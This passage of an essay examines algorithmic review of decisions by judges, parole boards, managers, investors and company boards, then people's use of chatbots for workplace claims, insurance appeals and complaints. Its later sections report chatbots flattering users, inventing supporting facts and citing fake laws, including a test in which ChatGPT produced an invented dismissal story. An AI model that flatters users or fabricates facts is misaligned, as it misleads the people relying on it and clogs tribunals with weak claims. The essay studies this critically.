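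Angelova and colleagues also relied on the near-random assignment of cases. They studied the minority of judges who beat the algorithm when they overrode it, and collected facts the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. Adding these facts made the decisions of the judges who beat the algorithm easier to predict, but not those of the other judges.

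The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which reveals little about risk. So extra information helped some judges and misled others. The study included only 62 judges and about one in ten beat the algorithm, so this explanation is based on roughly six people.

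### What happens when courts use risk scores

Most courts that use risk scores have much simpler tools than these models. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one machine-learning system in real use for predicting reoffending, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The scores that courts use for bail are moderately accurate. When one defendant went on to miss court or reoffend and another did not, the first had the higher risk score between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

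The strongest evidence on the effect of risk scores comes from the first randomised trial of one in a working court, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score decided in line with its recommendation 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes as judges who didn't see it. The score alone would have done worse than the judges, because it recommended cash bail too often.

Less rigorous studies are a little more encouraging. A review of 22 of them found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing score faded over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most.

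The large gains that Kleinberg and colleagues report are estimates of what a better model could achieve if courts followed it. The field studies show what happened when judges received a weaker score as advice and often overrode it. Neither the estimates nor the field studies show what would happen if a court used a good model to choose which decisions a second judge should re-examine.

### A second look at unusual parole refusals

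In *The Recon Approach*, Bell, Hong and colleagues (2022) proposed using software to review parole decisions in California, where a board decides whether people serving life sentences can leave prison. Their model would learn how the board usually decides and pick out refusals that don't fit the pattern, rather than predict whether someone will reoffend.

1. Language software extracts facts from the transcripts of past hearings, such as the offence and the person's record in prison. Bell and colleagues worked with about 35,000 transcripts.
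2. Researchers look for patterns across the decisions, including the influence of things that should not matter, such as race.
3. For each person the board refused, a model estimates how likely the board would normally have been to release someone with that record.
4. A person examines the most surprising refusals again.

The review would be advisory, and the people who re-examined a refusal would be responsible for the new decision. The proposal is meant to give the public, as well as the board, a way to find unfair decisions. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) suggests the approach could also work for Social Security hearings and asylum claims.

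A surprising refusal may still be correct. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 people an 80% chance of release, and its estimates are accurate on average. The board will refuse about 200 of them. Some of those refusals may be mistakes, but others may rest on information the model lacked, such as a threat made during the hearing that the software failed to extract.

The board could test the flags with a blind review like the one suggested for Medicare, mixing flagged refusals with others chosen at random. If the reviewers would reverse 30% of the flagged refusals and 10% of the others, the model is finding cases that deserve attention.

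Researchers need the board's records for this work, and California's prison department has resisted providing them. Saira Hussain, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told San Quentin News that her clients wanted to use machine learning and that the department was repeating arguments it had already lost in court.

### Whether consistency spreads an old bias

If past decisions were biased, a system that looks for unusual decisions will treat the bias as normal. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months, but judges give 30 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The average squared error is the square of the shared bias plus the square of the spread:

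6² + 8² = 100.

If every judge gave the average sentence, the spread would disappear and the error would fall to 6² = 36. That is a large improvement, but every sentence would still be six months too long.

Suppose the correct sentence in a case is 24 months, but judges give 30 on average, and the court warns any judge whose sentence is more than 10 months from that average. A judge who gives 18 months is warned, although the sentence is only 6 months too short, while a judge who gives 38 months is not warned, although the sentence is 14 months too long. If judges respond to the warnings, their new sentences will cluster more tightly around 30 months, and software that learns from those sentences will treat 30 months as even more normal.

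A model that Kleinberg and colleagues trained to imitate bail judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, presumably because it left out their day-to-day inconsistency. But a model that imitates judges will also copy the mistakes they share, such as giving too much weight to the current charge.

California's parole records contain a bias of this kind. In her thesis, *Project recon*, Jenny Hong found racial disparities in the quality of candidates' lawyers and in how much of a voice candidates had in their own hearings. Both factors predicted the parole board's decision even after she controlled for the facts of the case.

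Which decisions a second-look system flags depends on which facts its model uses. Suppose a candidate with a good prison record and a poor lawyer has a 70% chance of release based on the record alone, but only a 40% chance once the model includes the lawyer. If the board refuses release, the model that includes the lawyer would not flag the refusal as unusual. A model that uses only legally relevant facts is more likely to flag it. Designers should therefore study patterns in how lawyers and race influence decisions, but leave both out when estimating what a normal result would be.

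Leaving race out of the model isn't enough, because other facts may correlate with it. For example, Black defendants in the US tend to be younger than white defendants, so a model that uses age can still treat the two groups differently. The designers would have to compare the flags across groups, and to do that they would have to choose what equal treatment means.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
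| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled likely to reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled correctly | 300 | 120 |
| Labelled wrongly | 200 | 80 |
| Share of labels that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of harmless people labelled | 40% | 10% |

The label is equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in Group 1 is four times as likely to receive it as one in the other group. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score can't equalise both the label's reliability and harmless people's chance of receiving it, except in unusual circumstances. Removing bias therefore partly means deciding which errors to equalise, and someone has to take responsibility for that decision.

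Bias in past decisions is a strong argument against binding reviews that check whether new decisions are consistent with past ones. It is a weaker one against the parole proposal, where a person re-examines the case and the board's patterns are also studied. Without any such system, the old bias remains and is harder to see.

### Whether a flag weakens judicial independence

Judges need to be able to reach an unusual result when the law and the facts require it, without fearing for their careers. Appeal courts routinely overturn their decisions, so judges don't need protection from all correction. A claimant gains nothing from the independence of a judge who refuses almost everybody. The danger is that a flag from the software will give someone a new way to pressure the judge before or after a decision.

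The SSA has some safeguards against this. Federal personnel law limits how far the agency can review its judges' decisions. The appeals office also built a model that estimated each pending claim's chance of success. The office used the estimates to move likely grants forward in the queue, but hid them from the people deciding the cases. Insight's alerts are less intrusive than such estimates, because a judge can often fix a gap in the reasons without changing the result.

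The data that Insight produces could be more of a threat than its alerts. The Social Security Administration's *INSIGHT* (2020), a public description of the dataset, says the data include previously unavailable information on the quality of decisions and could support predictive models and workload analysis. The appeals office already used other data to examine how individual judges applied policy, mainly to plan training. Ranking judges by their number of alerts would create the risk that people write whatever avoids an alert, as at Penda's clinics.

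France, by contrast, has made it a crime to use data on named judges to analyse or predict their behaviour. The ban protects judges from pressure, but it also makes it harder for the public to find out that a person's chances depend on which judge hears the case. The EU's AI Act takes a middle course by exempting some tools that detect departures from past decisions, under conditions described in a later section.

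Requiring decision-makers to give reasons is a milder form of pressure. San Quentin News reports that New York's parole board must explain a refusal that departs from a person's score on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment. The explanation helps the person challenge the refusal, and it may reveal a fact that the score left out. But the requirement also makes departing from the score more work than following it. Albright's research on bail recommendations suggests that even a mild official signal can change decisions.

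In the parole proposal, the flag comes after the board has decided, so it can't influence that hearing. But board members would know that someone might re-examine their refusals and not their releases. They might then grant release more often because it is less likely to cause them trouble, like the tennis officials who called more close balls in. That would prevent some mistaken refusals, but also some correct ones. The board could reduce this pressure by also re-examining a sample of releases and by keeping the results out of members' performance reviews.

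## Companies: machine checks on managers' decisions

Managers have no equivalent of judicial independence, so a company can inspect, block or score their decisions much as it likes, within employment and data-protection law. Companies can also often see how a decision turned out, such as how long a new employee stayed, what a product earned or how an investment performed. Researchers have used these records to study whether managers who overrule a machine have useful information that the machine lacks.

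### Managers who overruled a hiring test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Workers spent their first several weeks in paid training, and the median worker left after 99 days, so the firms badly wanted people who would stay.

The firms bought an online test of applicants' skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm based on the records of earlier workers rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Personnel managers saw the colour before they chose, and could ignore this advice. A firm could also use the recorded ratings to check each manager's choices afterwards.

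The test provided useful information. Locations adopted it at different times, and workers hired with it stayed about 25% longer than those hired without it.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases where a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Suppose five green applicants and five lower-rated yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The manager has passed over two greens for that yellow, which makes two exceptions. The maximum would be 4 × 5 = 20, if the manager hired four yellows and passed over all five greens, so the exception rate is 2 / 20 = 10%. The average rate was 22%.

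Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Where a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, hires' stays were 6% shorter, or about six days on a job of median length. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

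The reason for inferring bias or error comes from a simple model of what a manager wants from an applicant:

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the applicant's value to the firm, and b is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken impression of talent. The weight k runs from 0 to 1. A manager with k = 0 makes an exception to the test only after learning something useful about a, perhaps in the interview. The managers who made the most exceptions hired worse people, which suggests that k is above zero for many managers. If k were zero for all of them, those who made the most exceptions would have had the best private information and hired the best people. Since b covers both favouritism and honest misjudgement, the study can't show which led to the worse hires.

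There are other possible explanations. The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held when they looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as jobs. The green applicants might also have been unusually weak in some months. To check this, the researchers looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over but the firm later hired. The greens among them stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellows, though the 4% estimate is imprecise. The applicants hired later may have been better than those never hired, which would exaggerate these gaps.

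At the six firms with data on output per hour, it was no higher among workers hired by managers who made many exceptions. This suggests that these managers were not accepting shorter stays in return for faster workers.

These findings don't show that every exception was a mistake, or that firms should take the choice away from managers altogether. A firm could instead cap the number of exceptions, or show managers how long their past hires stayed. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that a manager's own impressions may be more useful when hiring for skilled jobs or jobs that involve teamwork.

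### Blocking managers' price cuts at Zalando

Hiring records can show that a manager overrules the test too often, but not which of those decisions were wrong. Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, tried to identify individual bad decisions. Almog and colleagues cite its experiments as an example of algorithmic review.

An algorithm sets Zalando's prices separately for each country, with discounts of up to 70%. Managers who specialise in a type of clothing can then cut a price further, for example if they notice that a style is going out of fashion before the sales data show it. But they have to choose one discount for all countries, even if a product is selling well in some of them. Their changes affected about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

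*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials in which Zalando blocked such changes. For each change, the company's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's, and ranked the changes by the difference. In the first trial, Zalando took the worse-ranked half, which covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection for 15 days without the managers' knowledge. The second trial covered 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and Zalando blocked managers' changes regardless of rank.

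| Changes that Zalando blocked | Price | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: worse-ranked half only | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial: all changes | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (could be chance) |
| Second trial: results for the worse-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (could be chance) |
| Second trial: results for the better-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

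The figures cover products whose prices managers had tried to cut. The 237% compares the gain with the size of the profit or loss that these products would otherwise have made. Half of the products, taken together, would have made a loss, so the percentage does not mean that Zalando tripled a substantial profit. Huelden and colleagues don't give the gain in euros.

Blocking every change stopped good decisions as well as bad ones. Taken at face value, the second trial implies that blocking only the worse-ranked half would have raised profit on these products by about 5%, though that could also be chance. The company's own forecasting tools ranked the managers' changes to the algorithm's prices, so the ranking could easily have favoured the algorithm every time. But the managers' better-ranked changes did earn more than the algorithm's prices, which suggests that the ranking could identify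 good human decisions as well as bad ones.

However, two weeks may be too short to judge a price cut. Managers often cut prices to clear stock, and clothes that don't sell this month may need a larger discount at the end of the season. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, which had an interest in showing that its tools worked. Random assignment limits how much this could have affected the results.

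Keeping the screen secret from managers made the first trial cleaner, but it would be a poor way to run a permanent system. Managers can't learn from cancellations they don't know about, and they might have to answer for stock that went unsold at a price someone else chose. If they knew about the screen, they might propose better discounts, or just smaller ones that would pass.

### Scoring portfolio managers in Norway

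Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world at about $2.1 trillion. Soon after Nicolai Tangen became NBIM's chief executive, he promised to "put our mistakes into a system", according to AMWatch's *World's biggest wealth fund builds tool to fix investment errors*. NBIM built the Investment Simulator, which analyses past orders placed by the people who choose the fund's investments.

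The software scores habits such as when managers trade, how much they buy and how they respond to events. One common fault is selling winning shares too soon and holding losing ones too long. Top1000funds' *How NBIM spots portfolio managers’ biases using AI* says the tool covers all the fund's own active managers in its sector strategies, as well as outside firms that invest for it. By the end of 2025 it was in use for 159 share portfolios, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 25 close out report*.

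Managers receive advice based on their scores. Thomas Larsen, who oversees some of the outside firms, said that managers who time their trades well are told to "swing bigger", while those who tend to lose money by trading get the opposite advice (Top1000funds, *Inside NBIM’s AI playbook to hone investment edge*, 2025). Staff can also check their record before they place an order. In London Business School's *What would you ask Norges Bank Investment Management CEO Nicolai Tangen*, Tangen said that they run the order through the simulator, which shows how often their similar trades have succeeded.

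The fund starts these reviews, and the manager decides what to do with the result. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Strategy 28*, its plan for 2026 to 2028, promises that technology will "augment our judgment, not replace it". Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026) reports that the fund expects eventually to let AI make some limited investment decisions, but that the tools still make too many errors.

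Tangen says that managers now hold winners for longer and drop losers sooner, but he gave no figures. The fund's published returns don't show whether this helped. Over 2023 to 2025, its own stock-pickers reduced its return relative to its benchmark by 0.02 percentage points a year, and nobody knows how they would have performed without the simulator. Tangen (2026), in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global*, partly credits AI for a 30% cut in trading costs, but cheaper trading doesn't show that managers chose better shares. The fund plans to extend the simulator to more portfolios, and could test it by choosing at random which ones get it first.

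A score based on past trades can also reflect luck rather than skill. Suppose a manager's trades succeed 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 2,200 independent trades, or 22 years of trading at 100 trades a year. It would take even longer if the software assessed each type of trade separately. The fund also wants its managers to think long-term and make fewer decisions, which would leave fewer trades to assess.

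It also wants them to go against the crowd without fear. Whether they do may depend on who can see the scores. Sumer Dewan, the co-head of equity trading, described calling up a behavioural analysis of whoever had sent in a trade, though it isn't clear whether he can already do this. Managers who expect colleagues to look at their scores might avoid a sound trade because it resembles one of their own known faults.

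### Whether directors may, or must, consult an AI

Directors on a company's board may have to defend their decisions in court. Langenbucher (2024), in *AI Judgment Rule(s)*, explains that the business judgment rule usually protects them. Under this rule, an American court presumes that directors took proper care, and it upholds their decision if they acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest, and informed themselves as a reasonably prudent person would. The court doesn't judge whether the decision was good, because shareholders want boards to take risks and directors often have to act quickly on incomplete information. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, note that most legal systems have this rule or an equivalent.

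German law is stricter. Directors have to prove that they met the conditions, and courts expect them to gather more information.

Directors can also rely in good faith on reports from officers and employees under section 141(e) of the corporate law of Delaware, the US state whose law governs many large companies. They can rely on an outside expert too, if they reasonably believe the expert is competent and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. In a German case about a plan to raise capital, the board had followed a lawyer's advice that turned out to be wrong. The court held that directors must also check for themselves whether an expert's opinion is plausible.

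These rules assume that the adviser is a person, so they are hard to apply to an AI. Better Boards describes the same difficulty in Australia, where directors may rely on persons because the law can hold those persons to account. Langenbucher's deeper objection is that a director can ask a human expert why something is likely to happen. Suppose a board asks an AI what price investors will pay when the company first sells its shares to the public. The AI may have found that such sales go better when there are more coffee shops near the stock exchange. A director would discount that reason at once, but may not learn of it, because some systems don't reveal what their forecasts depend on.

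One objection is that the law protects directors' hunches even when they can't explain them. Langenbucher answers that the law still expects the judgement to be the directors' own. Her point about dialogue has weakened since 2024, because directors can now question an LLM at length. But its answers may be no more reliable than ChatGPT's reasons for cancelling humanities grants. A board would learn more by checking how often the system's earlier forecasts came true. The law firm Goodwin (2026) similarly advises that untested AI output can't replace a board's independent judgement.

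A duty to consult AI is harder to establish, and Langenbucher cites no judgment against a director for failing to do so. She does say that a board that doesn't use AI risks neglecting a tool that may become standard. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, quotes an adviser who asks whether directors who oversee cyber-security without such tools are meeting their duty of care. The argument for a duty is stronger for risks and legal compliance, where courts expect a thorough search for information, than for a takeover, where the American rule requires only a reasonable one.

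If a board consults an AI and then rejects its warning, there is a record of the warning. Rejecting it is not in itself a breach, because the rule protects the board's right to disagree. But directors who can't explain why they disagreed will find it harder to show that they took care, much like a radiologist who overrode a correct AI.

Such records reached the Delaware Court of Chancery in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026), after Krafton's chief executive had consulted ChatGPT about avoiding a $250 million payment to the former owners of a games studio. The court found that Krafton had broken its contract by dismissing the studio's leaders and taking control, and it gave the studio's chief executive his job back (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, 2026, *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*). The case was about a contract rather than directors' duties,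 but Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* draws the wider lesson that executives' questions to an AI may not have the confidentiality of legal advice.

Some scholars want new rules. Montagnani and Passador (2026) argue that courts defer to boards because they assume a human judgement lies behind each decision, and that this assumption is no longer safe. Hinks (2026), in *Directors ‘should be liable’ for AI boardroom use*, reports a proposal by two Italian professors to hold directors liable if they can't show that they understood and documented the AI's part in a decision. This would discourage directors from deferring blindly to AI, though it could also lead boards to add boilerplate to their minutes.

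A simpler option under the present rules is for a board to write down its provisional decision and reasons, ask the AI for objections, and then record which ones it accepted and why. The provisional decision is evidence that the directors used their own judgement, and the record of their response to the objections is evidence that they informed themselves.

### An employee who asks for a review of a promotion

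Junior employees usually can't start a review of decisions that affect them. Suppose Ana, who handles claims at an insurance company, applies to lead her team. Her manager, Ben, chooses a colleague and tells Ana that she lacks leadership experience. She thinks this is unfair and wants a machine to check Ben's decision. Whether she can get that check depends on who is allowed to request one.

| Who may start the review | What it does for Ana | What it means for Ben |
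|---|---|---|
| Ana | She needs nobody's permission, but may fear annoying Ben | He has to explain the decisions that people dispute |
| Ben's superior | It helps only if the superior takes an interest in her case | The superior could check any of his decisions without telling him |
| The personnel department | It could find unfair refusals that nobody dared to dispute | It could build up a record of all his decisions |
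| The works council, an elected body that represents employees in some countries | She has support, and need not confront Ben alone | He faces a review only when someone complains or a pattern appears |

Giving Ana the right to ask for a check protects her most directly. Some people with good cases still won't ask, just as baseball players let many wrong calls stand, so it helps if the works council can ask on an employee's behalf. If the company worried about getting too many requests, it could limit each employee to one unsuccessful request a year.

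Routine checks by the personnel department would reach the people who stay silent, but they can easily be unfair to managers. Suppose a company has 40 equally fair managers, each of whom refuses ten promotions a year, and the machine flags a random 20% of refusals as wrong. About five managers will have four or more refusals flagged by chance alone. If the department ranks managers by number of flags, those five will look biased.

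### What the machine needs to read

The machine can check whether Ben's reasons are consistent with the file and whether he applied the same standard to both candidates. It can't determine whether Ana would have led the team better because, as with a refused loan, nobody will see how she would have done.

To check Ben's decision, the machine needs the criteria the company published for the job, both applications so that it can compare them, and the reasons Ben wrote down before anyone asked for a review. If the files show that Ana ran the team for eight months while its leader was on leave, and that her colleague has led a team for three months, the machine should flag Ben's reason as inconsistent with the record.

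Appraisals need particular care, because Ben probably wrote them. If he has underrated Ana for years, the file will support his decision, and the machine won't flag it. The company should therefore also give the machine evidence from other people, such as earlier managers, and records of her results that don't depend on Ben's opinion.

Ben may also have private information. Perhaps two members of the team complained about Ana during those eight months and asked him not to write it down. He should be able to add the complaints after the machine flags his decision, with a note that they were added late, and Ana should be able to respond to their substance without learning who complained.

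A binding review would be a mistake here because it would take the job from a colleague who has done nothing wrong, based on a file that may omit what matters most. Someone other than Ben should read the objection, decide whether to reopen the choice, and take responsibility for the result. The company could correct a mistake more easily if it told the candidates privately and waited a week before announcing the promotion.

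Ben will know that a disappointed candidate can ask for a review, so he may start to choose whoever looks best on paper. In the routine jobs that Hoffman and colleagues studied, that might have been an improvement. Leading a team depends more on qualities that don't show up well in a file, so the company could pass over some good leaders.

### Who may see the answer

Ana should see the machine's answer, the exact question and the material about her, but not her colleague's file. Ben should see the answer at the same time and be able to reply before anyone acts on it. The person who rules on the objection needs to see all of this material. If Ana can't see the answer, the review mainly serves the company, which could find out that her complaint was justified and not tell her.

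The review becomes surveillance of managers when the company uses it to judge Ben rather than his decision about Ana. This happens if his superior can run it secretly, or if the results go into Ben's appraisal. Even a review that Ana starts can become surveillance if the personnel department keeps every result under Ben's name. He would then have good reason to agree with the machine whatever he thought of the candidates.

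The company still needs to know if one department keeps refusing women or older staff. It could give the works council yearly totals by department, without managers' names, and open a separate inquiry if a difference is too large to be chance. In a department with only one manager, the totals would identify that person, so the company would have to combine small departments. It also shouldn't promise Ana or Ben complete confidentiality, since a court could order it to hand over the machine's answer if Ana sued.

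## Employees, patients and citizens who bring their own AI analysis

An employee in Ana's position can paste her manager's decision into ChatGPT, ask whether it was fair, and send the answer to her employer or a tribunal, without waiting for her company to offer a review. Patients do the same with health insurers' refusals, and citizens with the decisions of public bodies. The person affected starts the review, chooses what to give the AI and writes the question. The answer has no formal effect until someone with authority reads it and agrees. Whoever files it is responsible for its mistakes.

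### Claims against employers

Greg Baker, a casual lecturer in computing at Macquarie University in Sydney, was discussing his career with ChatGPT when it suggested that a recent law might entitle him to a permanent part-time job. The university turned him down, so he took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, without a lawyer. He gave ChatGPT his emails and meeting records and had it search hundreds of earlier rulings for useful comparisons. He won in August 2026, in what was, according to Information Age, the first test of the law.

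Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case* points out that the legal argument was fairly ordinary. ChatGPT mainly helped Baker discover that he had a case and present it in a form the tribunal could use. He was an unusual user, who paid US$200 a month for ChatGPT and set up AI agents to check their own work.

Many people now use AI in cases before the Fair Work Commission. The Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to the end of April, almost as many as in the whole previous financial year, itself a record. The Commission hired Pivot Management Consulting to find out how people were using AI. HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 408 applicants Pivot surveyed had used AI to prepare or manage their case, and that about 60% of those users relied on a free version.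 Commission members saw signs of AI use, by one side or both, in 50% to 75% of their cases.

The Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected its workload to have grown by over 70% in three years. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that he considered it "the only reasonable inference" that AI was the main cause. Pivot's survey allows a rough test of that. Suppose the workload rose from 100 cases to 170, and 40% of the applicants, or 68, used AI. For AI to explain even half of the growth, about half of those 68 would have to be people who would not have applied without it. That is plausible, and Baker says he would never have brought his case without AI. But disputes had been shifting from groups of workers to individuals for about ten years, starting well before ChatGPT, so some of the growth probably has other causes.

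In Britain, claims against employers rose by 39% in a year and the backlog of individual claims reached 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Senior judges partly blame AI. The law firm Irwin Mitchell disagrees about the backlog, arguing in *Employment Tribunals in crisis* that the tribunals once handled many more claims and have since lost capacity. A justice minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government had made no formal assessment of AI's effect, according to Parallel Parliament's *Employment Tribunals Service* (2026).

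The evidence is stronger for interim relief, an obscure procedure that allows a tribunal to order an employer to reinstate a dismissed worker or keep paying their wages while the case continues. Tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year, and the number has grown more than a hundredfold, which a general rise in disputes can't explain. Few employees would have known to ask for interim relief, but a chatbot can suggest it to anyone who mentions whistleblowing. 42BR's *Judges warn that AI-generated claims for interim relief are clogging up* reports that the judges who run the tribunals said the new applications often showed signs of AI.

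Many disputes never reach a tribunal. Irwin Mitchell's *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025) reports a survey of 200 personnel professionals, 60% of whom suspected that an employee had used AI to write at least one grievance. Their suspicions may be wrong, and the survey doesn't show how often AI-assisted claims succeed.

### Appeals against health insurers

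Companies that help patients appeal against insurers' refusals publish success rates. Claimable, an American start-up, charges about $50 to write an appeal. Its co-founder, Warris Bokhari, told TIME (2026) that 80% of its appeals succeed and that it has recovered more than $30 million for patients. He put the success rate at 75% in WABE's *AI-powered tool Claimable helps patients fight insurance claim denials*.

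These are the company's own figures, and its success rate could be excellent or ordinary, because it is hard to know what to compare it with. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, by the health policy research group KFF, found that patients won about 44% of appeals under insurance that Americans buy for themselves through the Affordable Care Act. But in Medicare Advantage in 2023, when few patients can have had help from AI, insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed refusals. Claimable also handles only certain conditions, and patients with hopeless cases are less likely to pay $50.

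The number of appeals probably matters more than the success rate. KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of refusals. If an insurer refused a million claims, and patients appealed 1% of them and won 44% of those appeals, they would get 4,400 refusals reversed. If AI raised the share appealed to 5%, they would get 15,000 reversed, even if weaker cases lowered the overall success rate to 30%.

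AI suits insurance appeals because the patient has to match a medical record to the wording of a policy, which is tedious but not hard to understand. Joani Reisen had taken the same drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for more than a decade when her insurer stopped covering it, calling it "experimental". Two appeals failed, even with her doctors' support. She won after using Counterforce Health, a free service that writes letters based on successful appeals, according to iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025). A third letter written without AI might also have worked, but many patients would have given up by then.

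Counterforce also sends copies of its letters to state insurance regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. A regulator who receives hundreds of these letters could notice an insurer repeating the same mistake, a pattern no single patient could see.

### Complaints to public bodies

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about the EU's administration. It handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54% from 2,264 the year before, and believes this is partly because AI tools now suggest the office to people who ask for help (European Ombudsman, 2026). The number of inquiries rose by only 19%, from 415 to 492. Either most of the extra complaints gave the office nothing it could investigate, or it lacked the staff to investigate more of them.

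Other complaints bodies report similar growth. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority told Capital Brief that it received over 30,000 complaints between January and March 2026, 23% more than a year earlier. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom of information requests to collect monthly figures from a dozen complaints services in Britain and found a broad upward trend. He calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial, since people may have more to complain about. The most direct measurement he cites is from the US, where researchers found signs of LLM-written text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles disputes with banks and lenders.

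The American evidence also suggests that AI may especially help people less proficient in English. An official can't correct a decision if the complaint doesn't make clear what went wrong. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) tells agencies that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that agencies benefit from clearer complaints too.

### Wrong law, false facts and too many pages

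Sadnan Khan's claim against the supermarket chain Aldi went much worse than Baker's. Under Australian law, an employee generally needs six months' service to claim unfair dismissal, counted up to the day the employer gives notice. Khan started work on September 29, 2025 and received notice on March 26, 2026, three days short of six months. That evening he filed an AI-written claim that counted his service into April.

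Commission staff pointed out the problem within two days. The member handling the case later wrote to Khan twice and quoted the rule in plain English. Khan replied with more AI-written arguments that didn't address it, and conceded only at the hearing. The Commission ordered him to pay A$1,230 towards Aldi's costs, which is rare in a tribunal where each side normally pays its own. Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026) explains that he had to pay because he failed to check the AI's material against the Commission's guidance, not because he used AI.

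Khan's AI misled him without inventing anything, by applying a real rule to the wrong date. But AI-written complaints also often contain fake laws and rulings, which cause delays, according to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service (Lipson, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*). The head of South Africa's financial ombudsman scheme describes much the same problem (Wagiet, 2026, *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa*). Baker thinks such errors are already much rarer than they were a year or two ago. If he is right, the citations will improve faster than the claims, because an accurate quotation from a real case can still be irrelevant.

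False evidence is more serious than a false citation, because an official can look up a ruling but may have no independent copy of a contract or an invoice. Ashurst, a law firm that advises employers, describes Australian applicants who used AI to fabricate terms of their contracts. Deputy President Lake of the Commission treated such misrepresentations as evidence of dishonesty rather than ignorance. In the United States, an appeals board found that a government contractor may have used AI to falsify financial documents in a payment dispute (Robles, 2026, *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*).

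Length is a more ordinary problem. CCMA, a British association for contact centres, mentions a 27-page complaint about a bin collection. BTO's *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* repeats a *Financial Times* story about a 1,000-page grievance that came with a user guide. An employer can't safely skim such a document. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that somebody has to consider each point even when the claim as a whole has no merit, and a good point may appear as late as page 19.

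### Why chatbots side with the person asking

Hatcher tested ChatGPT by telling it that he had been dismissed and giving it a few basic facts. According to Dynamic Business, in under ten minutes it produced an application and a witness statement containing what he called "a substantially-invented story", and suggested that he could expect A$15,000 to A$40,000. The invented details made his case look stronger. This was a single test, so it can't show how often ChatGPT invents such details.

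Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured the tendency more systematically in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 LLMs, when asked for personal advice, endorsed the asker's conduct about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the AI more.

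That last result helps explain the tendency, because developers train LLMs partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people prefer to hear that they are right, the training rewards agreement. The experiments concerned personal quarrels rather than legal claims, and newer models may flatter less. But according to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026), Pivot reported the same pattern among the tribunal's applicants, whose expectations rose after "sycophantic or hallucinatory" answers.

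Encouragement from a chatbot may mean very little if the chatbot also encourages many workers with weak claims, and a worker cannot tell from its confident answer whether it does. Suppose 30 out of 100 dismissed workers have a strong claim, and a chatbot encourages 90% of them (27 people) and 60% of the 70 with weak claims (42 people). Only 27 of the 69 people it encourages, or 39%, have a strong claim. If it encouraged just 20% of the workers with weak claims, the figure would be 66%.

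People can reduce the problem by changing their prompt, since an LLM's verdict depends heavily on it. Khan, for example, could have pasted in the member's email and asked why Aldi would win. Pivot found that more careful users asked the AI to argue against their own case and checked its output against other sources. Those who accepted fluent answers at face value were more likely to bring weak claims and expect too much money.

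### How institutions have responded

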